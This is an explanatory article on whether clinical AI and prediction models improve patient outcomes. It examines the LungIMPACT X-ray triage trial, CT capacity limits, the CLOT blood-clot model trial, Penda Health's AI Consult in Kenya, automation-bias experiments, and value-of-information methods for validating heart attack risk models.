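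Hospitals traditionally read X-rays in the order they take them. AI software can examine each one almost immediately and move the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. The LungIMPACT trial tested whether this leads to faster diagnosis.

### Changing only the order of the queue

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) analysed 93,326 GP-requested chest X-rays from five NHS hospital trusts in England. All five trusts used Qure.ai's qXR software. On randomly chosen weekdays, the software moved abnormal-looking X-rays to the front of the reading queue. On the other weekdays the order didn't change, but whoever read an X-ray could still see the software's findings. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to*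 (2023), the only difference between the groups was when the AI's information was available.

The trial therefore measured the value of an earlier report. It can't show whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers, because both groups had AI assistance. The table combines the trial's published results with reporting times from UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, a statement from a research centre at the London hospital that led the trial.

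| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but no later difference was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups.

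Thirteen hours is about 1% of 53 days, so faster reports were unlikely to shorten the time to CT much unless they also sped up later steps. The confidence interval for the time to CT runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer, which is compatible with every patient having a scan 13 hours sooner but rules out a gain of much more than four days. The result for diagnosis is less precise because only 558 people had lung cancer. The time to diagnosis could have been about a week shorter or longer.

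The 53-day figure may make the 13 hours look too small, because it covers all 13,347 CT scans, and many of the patients scanned probably weren't on an urgent cancer pathway. Among the 2,766 scans that took place within 14 days, the median wait was eight days in both groups, and 13 hours is about 7% of that.

The two groups also shared scanners. Competition for CT slots, like competition for intensive care beds in the Taiwan trial, would have made prioritisation look better than it was, so the lack of a difference between the groups is more convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported more promising interim results, but the apparent reduction in time to CT did not last.

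### Where the AI and the radiologists disagreed

Earlier tests had found that qXR had high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff experiences that ran alongside the LungIMPACT trial. In the trial, qXR and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Expert reviewers found something that needed action in 24% of these.

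For 53 people later diagnosed with lung cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report had not identified an abnormality. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the radiologist also reported an abnormality. If all 53 had been diagnosed about 68 days sooner, they would have saved roughly 3,600 days in total. Diagnosing all 558 people with cancer 13 hours sooner would have saved about 300 days in total.

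This comparison gives an upper limit on what acting on those flags could have saved. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray, and the AI may have flagged something else. The 53 cases were also hard to pick out, since there was only one for every 533 disagreements. Still, the AI's greatest potential value in this trial was probably in finding cancers that radiologists overlooked, which the trial was not designed to measure.

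X-rays miss about one lung cancer in five. When neither the AI nor the radiologist found anything abnormal, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days, and changing the order in which the X-rays were read could not have helped those patients.

### Why a faster report did not lead to a faster scan

The value formula in the first section treats the benefit of treatment, b, as fixed. If b falls by d units for each day of delay, then

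value of earlier information = d × days by which treatment starts sooner

An earlier report matters only if it changes when treatment starts. That depends on whether the next step is delayed by the report or by something else.

A hospital with 20 CT slots a week and 100 patients on the waiting list has a five-week wait for a scan. If every scan request arrives 13 hours sooner, the order of the list and the speed of the scanner stay the same. Each patient gets the same slot as before, but waits 13 hours less for the X-ray report and 13 hours more for the scan.

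If requests arrive sooner only for flagged patients, each of these patients overtakes one or two others and is scanned about 13 hours earlier, while the people they overtake wait longer. The hospital could help flagged patients far more by moving them to the front of the CT list, which would save them up to five weeks.

Even without a long waiting list, appointment booking can also cancel out a small time saving for most patients. Suppose the scanner has free slots but a clerk books them once a week. About one patient in 13 will make an earlier round of bookings and be scanned a week sooner, with no change for the other 12.

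Nick Woznitza, who led LungIMPACT, gave a similar explanation in UCLH BRC's statement: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Under national guidance, patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, ideally on the same day. Across the whole trial, only 477 scans took place within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

An earlier trial without AI, radioX, supports this explanation. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomly assigned half-day sessions at a London hospital to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. The median reporting time was under an hour with immediate reporting and an hour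 with standard reporting, so the report arrived hardly any sooner. But the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

The offer of a same-day scan is the most likely reason. The size of the gain is uncertain, because only 49 of the 8,682 patients had lung cancer and the trial took place at one hospital. The researchers had planned to use time to treatment as the main outcome but replaced it with time to diagnosis, because the date of diagnosis was easier to define.

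The benefit of diagnosing lung cancer a month earlier is harder to estimate. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), an assessment for Scotland's health service, gives one-year survival for the most common type of lung cancer as 95% at stage I and 18.5% at stage IV. Earlier diagnosis therefore matters a great deal if it catches the cancer before it spreads. But the assessment also cites a 2022 review which concluded that nobody had established a link between waiting times and outcomes in lung cancer. Doctors may speed up care for the sickest patients, which would make short waits look harmful in observational data. The radioX paper, however, cites a randomised trial as evidence that rapid diagnosis can improve outcomes. Saving several months might allow doctors to catch a cancer at an earlier stage, which saving 13 hours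 would rarely do.

### When there are more flags than slots

Limited capacity can also reduce the value of a better model. Suppose a hospital has 20 urgent CT slots a week and its doctors use a 10% risk threshold for scanning. Its current model flags 20 people a week, of whom four have cancer. A better model flags 40, of whom eight have cancer. It correctly estimates a 25% risk for 24 of them and a 12.5% risk for the other 16.

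| Model and use of slots | People scanned | Cancers found | Net benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 20 | 4 | 4 − 16/9 = 2.2 |
| Better model, no limit on slots | 40 | 8 | 8 − 32/9 = 4.4 |
| Better model, 20 slots in order of arrival | 20 | 4 | 4 − 16/9 = 2.2 |
| Better model, 20 slots for the highest risks | 20 | 5 | 5 − 15/9 = 3.3 |

If the hospital scans flagged patients in order of arrival, the better model provides no extra benefit, even though an ordinary decision curve would show that it has twice the net benefit. If the hospital puts the other 20 patients on a waiting list, the list grows by 20 every week, and after ten weeks a newly flagged patient will wait ten weeks for an urgent scan.

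Using the predicted risks to allocate the slots recovers half of the lost gain. Recovering the rest would require more slots. Extra slots would add nothing with the present model because they would go unfilled, but 20 more would add 1.1 units a week with the better model. A hospital that assessed the better model and the extra slots separately could reject both, even if they were worth buying together.

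*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realised net benefit as the net benefit that a service can achieve within its limits. The last two rows of the table show this figure, which a hospital can calculate before anyone uses the model. It is still an upper limit on what patients gain, because staff may not act on every flag they have a slot for.

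Singh and colleagues describe a model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. They call the bed limit an absolute constraint. It becomes a relative constraint if the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. The hospital then recovers some of the lost net benefit, but each false positive carries a higher penalty.

The CT service could do something similar by postponing other patients' scans. Suppose a false positive in a borrowed slot does twice the usual harm, equal to 2/9 of the benefit of finding a cancer. The threshold for using a borrowed slot is then an 18% risk of cancer. Four patients with a 25% risk are still waiting, and scanning them adds 1 − 3 × 2/9 = 0.33 units. Scanning the 16 patients with a 12.5% risk would lose 14 × 2/9 − 2 = 1.1 units, so they should wait for an ordinary slot.

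When a service has limited capacity, ranking the highest-risk patients accurately matters more, because they are the only ones it can help. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models for choosing which patients should get help to avoid readmission. Staff could see roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the model with an AUROC of 0.85 saved significantly more money than the one with 0.73, because more of the patients it selected would otherwise have been readmitted.

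False positives are especially harmful when slots are scarce, and their number varies widely between chest X-ray systems. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison in which additional false positives ranged from 10 to 2,039 across systems. SHTG describes a British study in which another system detected 61% of lung cancers and flagged 17% of people without lung cancer. Only 5.6% of the people it flagged had lung cancer.

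A hospital can instead choose a cut-off that matches its capacity. Radiologists at NHS Grampian, a Scottish health board, did this with the system Annalise Enterprise CXR, knowing that a more sensitive cut-off would flag more X-rays as urgent than they could read. At the cut-off they chose, the system flagged 82% of the people with lung cancer and 9% of those without.

### Letting a flag lead directly to a scan

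Woznitza and colleagues recommend redesigning the pathway rather than using AI to prioritise the reading queue in this setting. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes their proposal that an AI flag should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer confirms it, a "downstream bundle of investigations". UCLH BRC adds that this should start before the patient leaves the department.

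Prioritisation could still be worthwhile if a flag led directly to a CT booking, but the human review would remain necessary. If qXR had wrongly flagged 9% of people without cancer, as Annalise did in Grampian, booking a scan for every flag would have meant about 8,300 unnecessary scans in LungIMPACT, three times the total number of scans that took place within 14 days.

NHS Grampian has tried a version of this pathway. Radiologists read the flagged X-rays urgently, and if they suspected cancer, a hospital coordinator requested the CT scan without waiting for the GP to do it. The hospital reserved 20 CT slots a week for these patients. SHTG compared 68 patients who had lung cancer under the new pathway with 113 from 2019:

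- The time from X-ray report to CT fell by six days (confidence interval 3.6 to 7.4).
- The average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, which could be due to chance.
- The share of patients with treatable cancer rose from 41% to 53%, which could also be due to chance.

The evaluation can't show how much of this was due to the AI, because Grampian introduced the software, the coordinator, the reserved slots and extra reporting sessions together. Other things may also have changed since 2019. The new pathway cost about £275,000 more than the old one, and the software accounted for less than a quarter of the added spending.

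In Grampian, radiologists' time was probably scarcer than CT slots. The hospital did an average of fewer than four urgent CT scans a week, but only 3% of flagged X-rays led to one, so radiologists had to read about 33 flagged X-rays urgently for each scan.

Nine hospitals in Glasgow tested a similar change with qXR, the software from LungIMPACT, in a study called RADICAL. Hospital staff could contact patients with suspected cancer directly to arrange a CT scan. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff and held discussions with eight patients. Staff said that qualifying patients now had a scan within a few days. But several radiologists complained of false flags, and some had found cancers that the software missed. Three staff who regularly read chest X-rays said the software slowed them down. Patients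 said they would prefer a few anxious days before a scan to a long period of uncertainty.

These are impressions from a small group of volunteers. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that the researchers evaluated 87,000 X-rays, but gives no figures for time to CT or diagnosis. Even a large improvement could not be attributed to the software alone because, as in Grampian, the software and the direct route to CT were introduced together. RadioX suggests that a direct route can work without AI. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some hospitals the direct route alone and others the direct route with AI prioritisation.

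Without waiting for such a trial, the UK government announced £20 million in June 2026 to extend AI for chest X-rays from half of England's NHS trusts to all of them by 2029. Its announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, cites early data that radiologists now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days for the most complex cases before. LungIMPACT shows that faster reporting need not lead to faster diagnosis, though saving four days could matter more than saving 13 hours. The announcement also calls the software a "second pair of eyes", a use that LungIMPACT did not test. NICE, which advises the NHS on new technologies, had earlier recommended against using such software for clinical decisions until there was more evidence, partly because unnecessary scans could overburden CT services.

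More scanning capacity could make the software more useful. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) reports that 125 more scanners, together with AI, are helping the NHS carry out a million extra scans a year. If some of that capacity goes to same-day CT for people with suspicious X-rays, getting the X-ray report 13 hours sooner could allow them to have the CT before they go home.

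## A clot-risk model and a clinic assistant: when clinicians decline or accept advice

In LungIMPACT, an earlier report made little difference because patients still had to wait for a scan. In other trials, the result depended more on how clinicians responded to advice. Doctors at an American children's hospital declined most of the recommendations based on an accurate model of blood-clot risk. Clinicians in Kenya wrote better treatment plans with an AI assistant, but patients treated without it did about as well.

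### Three in four recommendations declined

Children in hospital sometimes develop a clot in a vein, especially if they have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. Blood thinners may prevent clots but can also cause bleeding. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a model that estimates each child's risk of a clot and updates the estimate daily.

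The trial, called CLOT, ran at Vanderbilt's children's hospital in Tennessee from November 2020 to January 2022. Software randomly assigned 17,427 hospital stays to usual care or the intervention. In the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) checked the records of children whose predicted risk was 2.5% or more. If a blood thinner seemed suitable, the haematologist phoned or visited the child's doctors to recommend one.

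The model predicted clots well in the control group, with an AUROC of 0.80. It flagged 86% of the children who developed a clot and 10% of those who didn't. But 77 children (0.9%) in the intervention group developed a clot, compared with 58 (0.7%) in the control group. That is 2.2 more per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more. Doctors followed only 74 of the 287 recommendations (25.8%).

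Shannon Walker, who led the trial, told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the model had not failed and that doctors' reluctance could explain the result. Judging by the numbers, though, most of the opportunity to help patients seems to have been lost before any doctor declined the advice.

| Intervention group | Hospital stays | Clots |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,717 | 77 |
| Flagged by the model | 974 | 71 |
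| Recommended a blood thinner | 287 | 16 |
| Treated as recommended | 74 | 7 |

Of the 71 flagged children who developed a clot, 55 never had a recommendation. The haematologists did not work on the trial at weekends or on holidays, and they ruled out blood thinners for many other children for reasons such as planned surgery or a high bleeding risk. F. Perry Wilson, a Yale physician writing in The Hospitalist, estimates that weekends account for about 40% of the 55, or 22 clots. Only nine clots occurred after a doctor declined a recommendation.

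If doctors had accepted every recommendation and the drug had prevented all 16 clots among the children it was recommended for, the intervention group would still have had 61 clots, more than the control group's 58. Refusals alone therefore can't explain the result. Checking flags at weekends might have prevented more clots than persuading reluctant doctors.

### Was refusing a mistake?

Many of the doctors feared that a blood thinner would cause bleeding. Whether they were wrong depends on their treatment threshold, which is the clot risk at which the drug's benefit equals its harm.

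Suppose that the drug prevents half of clots and that a major bleed is as bad as a clot. A doctor who expects the drug to cause a major bleed in 1% of children should treat when the risk of a clot is above 2%, close to the 2.5% at which the model flagged a child, while one who expects major bleeds in 4% should treat only above 8%. Of the children with a recommendation, 5.6% developed a clot, even though some of them had the drug. The first doctor should therefore accept the recommendation for a typical child in this group and the second should decline it, although both believe the model.

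The trial was too small to show which doctor is right about bleeding. None of the 74 treated children had a major bleed and three had minor ones, but the true rate of major bleeds could still be as high as about 4%. Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blood thinners seldom caused serious bleeding in suitable children, and those studies are better evidence that some doctors were too cautious.

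The benefit of the drug is less certain. Clots developed in 9.5% of the children treated as recommended, compared with 4.2% of those whose doctors declined and 5.4% of flagged children in the control group. Doctors may have accepted the advice for the children at highest risk, as we would expect if their threshold for treatment was higher than the designers'. The differences could also be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the drug worked. Walker and colleagues suspect that the standard dose was too low for some children.

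Specialists had doubts about prevention well before the trial. The 2017 review *Venous Thromboembolism in Critical Illness and Trauma* warned that even with an ideal risk tool, nobody knew the right way to prevent clots in children. The more recent *Prediction models for venous thromboembolism in pediatric patients* still reports a lack of consensus on blood thinners.

Doctors sometimes declined for reasons unrelated to bleeding, such as a child being about to go home or likely to have a central line removed within a day. They knew something about the child's future risk that the model did not include.

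Some of the other refusals may well have been mistakes, but it is hard to tell because the haematologists did not include the predicted risk in their advice. A doctor with an 8% threshold would want to treat a child with a 12% risk but not one with a 3% risk, and would have heard the same recommendation for both. Giving doctors the number would let them apply their own threshold. It would also let researchers distinguish doctors who wanted a higher risk before treating from those who would not treat at any risk.

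Vanderbilt's researchers plan another trial to understand and overcome this reluctance. Following the haematologists' advice more often will help children only if blood thinners do more good than harm at the risk levels where the haematologists recommend them. A trial that randomly assigned flagged children to receive a blood thinner or not would test this directly.

### Better plans in Kenyan clinics

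Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, they can use AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during the visit using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green light means the tool found no problem, a yellow light offers advice the clinician can open, and a red light shows a warning the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision.

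*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Doctors in MARS-ED similarly saw a risk score only after making a plan. Penda's present version checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finishes it.

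Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The share of visits in which the AI group's notes first triggered a red warning also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%. If clinicians were learning from the warnings, some of the benefit would last even if Penda switched the tool off.

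*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures. These included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions and deaths.

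Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. For example, one clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one more).

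The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis (confidence interval 28% to 136%) and 71% higher for the treatment plan (25% to 134%).

Clinicians often followed the advice only in part. The panel of independent physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The panel mostly agreed with the advice, whereas doctors in CLOT had good reasons to doubt the treatment.

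### The most that perfect advice could prevent

If 2% of visits end in failure, even perfect advice that clinicians always followed could prevent at most 20 failures per 1,000 visits. The maximum was even lower in CLOT, where only about seven in 1,000 children in the control group developed a clot.

A real tool will achieve much less than the maximum gain. The shares in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the possible gain shrinks.

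| | Failures per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|
| All failures | 20 |
| Better care would have prevented them (half) | 10 |
| The tool also finds the problem (half of those) | 5 |
| The clinician also acts on the advice (two-fifths of those) | 2 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. Reliably detecting a fall from 20 to 18 would take about 146,000 patients, even ignoring that each clinician treats many of them. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, who worked on the trial, gives a similar figure of about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

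A small benefit can be worth paying for if the tool is cheap enough. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 visits, so if it prevented two failures in that many visits, each would cost $20 to prevent. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), which would more than cover the cost of running the model. The researchers decided to examine these costs only after the trial, and the figures leave out other expenses, such as building the tool into the record system. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool used little extra staff time.

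### Did the better plans matter?

The investigators think the trial may have missed a benefit. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston points out that many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better by themselves. A wrong prescription for a cold may do no visible harm, and in that case correcting it doesn't prevent a failure.

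The two Kenyan studies support this explanation. The reduction that Korom and colleagues found amounts to about 72 fewer visits per 1,000 with a treatment error. In the later trial, only about 20 visits per 1,000 ended in failure for any reason. The studies defined their outcomes differently, but most errors that reviewers find in notes evidently do not lead to failure within two weeks.

Two weeks may also be too short to show some of the benefits. A clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sign of a heart defect that a specialist later confirmed. She said that without the advice she would have sent him home. If his cold had cleared up and nobody had found the defect within 14 days, the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success.

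If such cases were common, though, we might expect clinicians with the tool to find more long-term disease. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool, and the difference could be due to chance. The tool also did not clearly improve the diagnosis of malnutrition or the correct use of antibiotics and malaria drugs. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest gain.

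The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Its advice was about what clinicians had written, and they could copy parts of that advice into the record. The panel then judged the diagnosis and treatment plan from that record.

A study in Nigeria suggests that advice can change health workers' decisions without clearly improving them. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics, who did not know which plans were assisted, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback also led to more laboratory tests for some conditions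 and fewer for others, without significantly increasing the number of cases found.

The Kenyan ratings therefore probably overstate how much care improved, though the lower spending on antibiotics suggests that some prescriptions did change. Penda's care was already unusually good. Earlier automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised its adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. The same tool might prevent more failures in clinics where care without it is worse.

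### When wrong advice changes decisions

Getting clinicians to follow advice more often also leads them to follow wrong advice more often. Experiments with written cases can measure this effect without putting patients at risk.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The 45 cases came from real patients, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each disease.

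Jabbour and colleagues separated 28 mostly wrong AI predictions from 107 mostly right ones. The mostly wrong predictions reduced clinicians' treatment accuracy from 62% to 50%, while the mostly right ones raised it from 76% to 81%, so the loss per decision was more than twice the gain.

We can use these figures to estimate when the advice would do more harm than good. If a share *w* of the predictions is misleading, the change in accuracy is

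5 × (1 − w) − 12 × w percentage points

This is zero when *w* is 5/17, or about 29%.

| Misleading predictions | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 12 | +33 |
| 21% (as in the 45 cases) | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| 30% | 35 | 36 | −1 |
| 50% | 25 | 60 | −35 |

The last column shows realised value, measured in correct decisions. It is negative in the bottom two rows. An ideal user would know how unreliable the advice was and could avoid this loss by working alone.

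The break-even share is a rough guide because it assumes that clinicians trust the AI equally however often it is wrong. They might learn to distrust one that misled them half the time. It also treats a missed treatment and an unnecessary one as equally bad. Good advice mainly prevented unnecessary treatment, cutting the false positive rate from 23% to 17%, and hardly changed the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed. Bad advice raised that share from 31% to 41%. If missing a treatment is worse than giving an unnecessary one, as Jabbour and colleagues think it may be for these patients, the advice becomes harmful at a lower share of misleading predictions.

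One remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of the clinicians a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each misleading prediction. Unnecessary treatment returned to about its usual level, but these clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the disease, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The experiment also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and no hospital could do that.

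### Reasons to believe the advice

Showing doctors the evidence behind an answer can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help them judge it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own.

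The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the realised value was clearly positive. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in the sources.

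Training doctors to use AI may not protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and could then consult ChatGPT about invented cases. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

### Using advice without obeying it

Advice can also help clinicians even when they would be wrong to follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations seemed better overall than what the doctors had done, but it did significantly worse in some kinds of complex cases, where doctors most want help.

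They then gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every possible choice. Some physicians saw a single recommendation, some saw several options to consider, and others saw options to avoid.

| Type of advice | Best choices made | Best choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
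|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation made much better choices than they would have by following it. They also did better than physicians without advice, although that difference could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. These similar treatments were far more likely to be among the best choices than treatments that differed more from the recommendation.

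The physicians resisted bad advice only partly. When shown a recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. The increase was not significantly larger when the recommendation was good.

An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of a tool's value. If these physicians had accepted every recommendation, they would have made fewer good decisions than with no AI. To know whether its doctors respond well to advice, a hospital has to count separately how often they accept good recommendations and how often they reject bad ones, which requires an independent judgement of each recommendation.

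The recommendation may have helped partly by making physicians think again. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven participants mentioned thinking harder because of the AI, and the experiment had no group that received only a reminder to reconsider. If a reminder worked equally well, the benefit would come from the interruption rather than the model's prediction.

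## Heart attack risk models: is more evidence worth collecting before use?

A hospital considering a prediction model usually knows how the model performed in a few hundred or a few thousand patients. A different sample of patients might have given a different result, so the hospital could adopt a model that does harm or reject one that would help. A larger study would reduce that risk, but it would cost money and take time.

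A doctor uses a prediction about one patient to choose a treatment, while a hospital or guideline panel uses a validation study to decide whether doctors should use the model at all. We can value both kinds of information the same way, by comparing the best decision with the information to the best decision without it.

### An advantage that depends on two deaths

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, worked through an example with data from GUSTO-I, a large international trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. They used the 17,796 patients from outside the United States to build a model that predicts death within 30 days from age, blood pressure, pulse and a few other characteristics. They imagined that only 500 of the 23,034 American patients were available to validate it. They set the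 threshold for more aggressive clot-dissolving treatment at a 2% predicted risk of death, which means finding one patient who would die is worth 49 unnecessary treatments.

The model had an AUROC of 0.85 in these 500 patients, 43 of whom died. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for what appear to be the same patients. The model put 149 of them below the 2% threshold, of whom 147 survived and two died. Compared with treating everyone, using the model avoids 147 unnecessary treatments but misses two patients who died. At a 2% threshold, avoiding 49 unnecessary treatments is worth one true positive, so avoiding 147 is worth three. The net gain is one true positive per 500 patients, or two per 1,000.

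If one more of those 149 patients had died, the model would have had no advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 5.0 fewer true positives per 1,000 patients to 5.5 more, so treating everyone could well be the better policy.

### What a study could add

A panel can recommend using the model, treating everyone or treating nobody. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the net benefit the panel can expect to lose by choosing without knowing which policy is best. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is how much of that loss a study of a given size would prevent on average.

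Suppose there is a 75% chance that the model gains four true positives per 1,000 patients over treating everyone, and a 25% chance that it loses four. On average it gains 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the panel should recommend it. A panel that knew whether the model gains or loses would use it in the first case and treat everyone in the second, for an average gain of 0.75 × 4 = 3. The EVPI is the difference between these averages, one true positive per 1,000 patients.

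A real study can point to the wrong scenario. If it is right 90% of the time, and the panel uses the model only after a favourable result, the average gain is

0.75 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 4 = 2.6

The EVSI is therefore 0.6 true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Chance that the study is right | Average gain over treating everyone, per 1,000 | Value of the study, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 2.0 | – |
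| 75% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 2.96 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A study that is right 75% of the time has no value to the panel, because even an unfavourable result would leave the two scenarios equally likely and give the panel no reason to drop the model. Similarly, a diagnostic test has no value if neither result can move a patient across the treatment threshold.

The total value of a study depends on how many patients the decision affects. A health service that sees 10,000 such patients a year, and expects to use the model for five years, would gain 30 true positives from the 90% study. If the study costs £200,000 and the service would pay £10,000 for each extra true positive, the study is worth doing because it needs to gain only 20 to cover its cost. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would gain only three, and should not pay for the whole study itself. If the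 study takes two years, the health service can use the results for only the 30,000 patients it sees in the remaining three years, and would gain 18 true positives, too few to cover the cost.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the general formula:

expected net benefit of sampling = M × EVSI − W × N

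M is the number of times doctors will face the decision, N is the number of patients in the study, and W is the burden of recruiting each patient, measured in true positives. The best study size is the N that makes this figure largest.

### From two scenarios to ten thousand

Real data are compatible with far more than two scenarios. Sadatsafavi and colleagues generate them by bootstrapping. A computer picks 500 patients at random from the original 500, returning each one before the next pick, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each resample represents a population that could plausibly have produced the data. The steps are:

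1. Draw a resample.
2. Calculate the net benefit of using the model and of treating everyone. Treating nobody scores zero.
3. Record the highest of the three.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the recorded values.
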